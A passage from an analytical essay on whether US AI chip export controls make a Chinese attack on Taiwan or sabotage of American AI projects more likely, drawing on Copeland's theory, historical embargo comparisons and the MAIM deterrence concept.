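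The Soviet case is only mildly reassuring about China. The Soviet Union had plenty of oil and never expected free access to Western technology, so on Copeland's theory the embargo gave it little new reason to fight. Nuclear weapons also made a direct war with the United States far more dangerous than it had looked to Japan in 1941. China has nuclear weapons too, but it depends on foreign trade far more than the Soviet Union did.

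### Would chip controls make an attack on Taiwan more likely?

Beijing claims Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips. Copeland fears that China might invade to secure its own supply. He wrote in 2022 that China got more than 90 percent of its high-tech chips from Taiwan. That June, a prominent Chinese economist had proposed seizing TSMC's factories if Washington imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Copeland advised the United States to assure Beijing that Taiwanese chips would keep coming, even if Washington withheld the Dutch machines needed to make them.

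The October 2022 controls followed less than two months later. China has not attacked in the four years since, whereas Japan attacked about four months after the 1941 embargo. This counts against the simplest version of Copeland's warning. But Chinese companies have kept some access to Taiwanese-made chips, so Beijing has never faced the complete cut-off he had in mind.

Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, doubt that an invasion could secure the chips. TSMC needs American design software, Japanese chemicals and Dutch machines with German optics, and it can reportedly disable its most advanced equipment remotely. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) also calls the island's factories "a hollow prize". The comparison with Indonesian oil fields is therefore weak on this point.

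Pham and Scholten worry instead that controls will leave China with less to lose from a war. An attack on Taiwan would cut China off from its foreign suppliers, which would hurt less if controls had already driven it to replace them. They therefore regard Chinese self-reliance as dangerous, while Copeland's theory suggests that a China with enough chips of its own would have less reason to fight. Researchers could check whether Chinese military pressure on Taiwan rises or falls as China imports fewer chips, but the result would be hard to interpret because China's armed forces are growing at the same time.

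Pham and Scholten concede that controls gain time, and that anyone who expects the greatest danger in the next few years might reasonably prefer the technological edge. They themselves assume that the risk of war is spread fairly evenly over time. They want narrower controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for removal, which would give China a reason for restraint.

The same problem with dependence affects a 2021 proposal by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip machinery if China invaded. *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney 2024) revisits the idea. The threat is weaker if controls have already cut China off from the chips it would lose. *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (Pottinger 2023) considers further restricting tools and design software so that China keeps importing chips and remains vulnerable. That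 may deter Beijing for a while, but on Copeland's theory it also preserves the motive for war.

A different danger is that China might attack to cut off America's chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that if Beijing believed it was falling irrevocably behind in AI, it could close the gap by stopping chip production in Taiwan, whether or not the factories survived. This would do the most damage before TSMC's American plants can operate independently, which they think is unlikely before 2030. China would also lose its supply of Taiwanese-made chips, but it would still have Huawei's domestic production.

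This argument depends on what Chinese leaders think AI can do and how soon. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say the leaders' views are unclear, and that China seems to be concentrating on practical applications. Internal discussions of an American breakthrough, or military plans timed to TSMC's progress in Arizona, would be much better evidence than speeches about national rejuvenation. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) sees more danger if AI develops slowly, because China might then become self-sufficient before the controls achieve much, and the risks around Taiwan could grow.

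Supporters of the controls reply that scarce compute makes China's forces weaker, and therefore less likely to win a war or start one. Modern forces use advanced chips in autonomous weapons and command systems. *Hard Then, Harder Now* notes that the economist Philip Hanson thought CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. But an army can do a lot with far fewer chips than a company needs to train a frontier model, and the same study cites reports that Chinese military institutions obtained restricted chips for nuclear-weapons and stealth research. A Chinese weapons programme delayed by a lack of compute would be good evidence for the supporters' argument, but slower chatbot releases would not.

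Several authors think that motives other than access to chips will decide whether China invades Taiwan. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Sherry Hsiao points out that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before large language models existed. She adds that Chinese regulators are considering whether to bar Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's. A ban would be odd if Beijing planned to invade to get those factories, but it would make sense if Beijing expected a war to destroy them.

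The timing of China's military pressure also suggests political motives. In August 2022 China held large exercises and fired missiles after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It did nothing comparable after the US imposed chip controls that October. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves expect political considerations to come first. If chip controls matter, they probably affect when China would act more than whether it wants Taiwan, much as the oil embargo affected Japan's timing.

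### Sabotage by a state that falls behind

China could also attack American AI projects without invading anyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project, for instance by cyberattack, if it fears the project is about to give the rival overwhelming power. Because each side can do this to the other, neither dares to race for dominance. The paper compares MAIM to nuclear deterrence and says it is describing this situation, not recommending attacks.

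On this account, chip controls would give Beijing more reason to sabotage the leading American laboratory if they helped the United States approach a decisive lead. The danger would depend more on how close that laboratory seemed to a breakthrough than on how many chips China had. Refusing to rent a Malaysian data centre to a video app company is unlikely to provoke an attack on a data centre in the United States.

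*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) questions whether such a standoff would last. Governments would have to be able to see and disrupt one another's projects. Security would need to keep the technology from terrorists and criminals while still letting rival states get in. That may be possible while frontier training requires many thousands of chips in large buildings, but that requirement could change.

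Customer checks would let Washington see some Chinese projects, but would show Beijing nothing of American ones.
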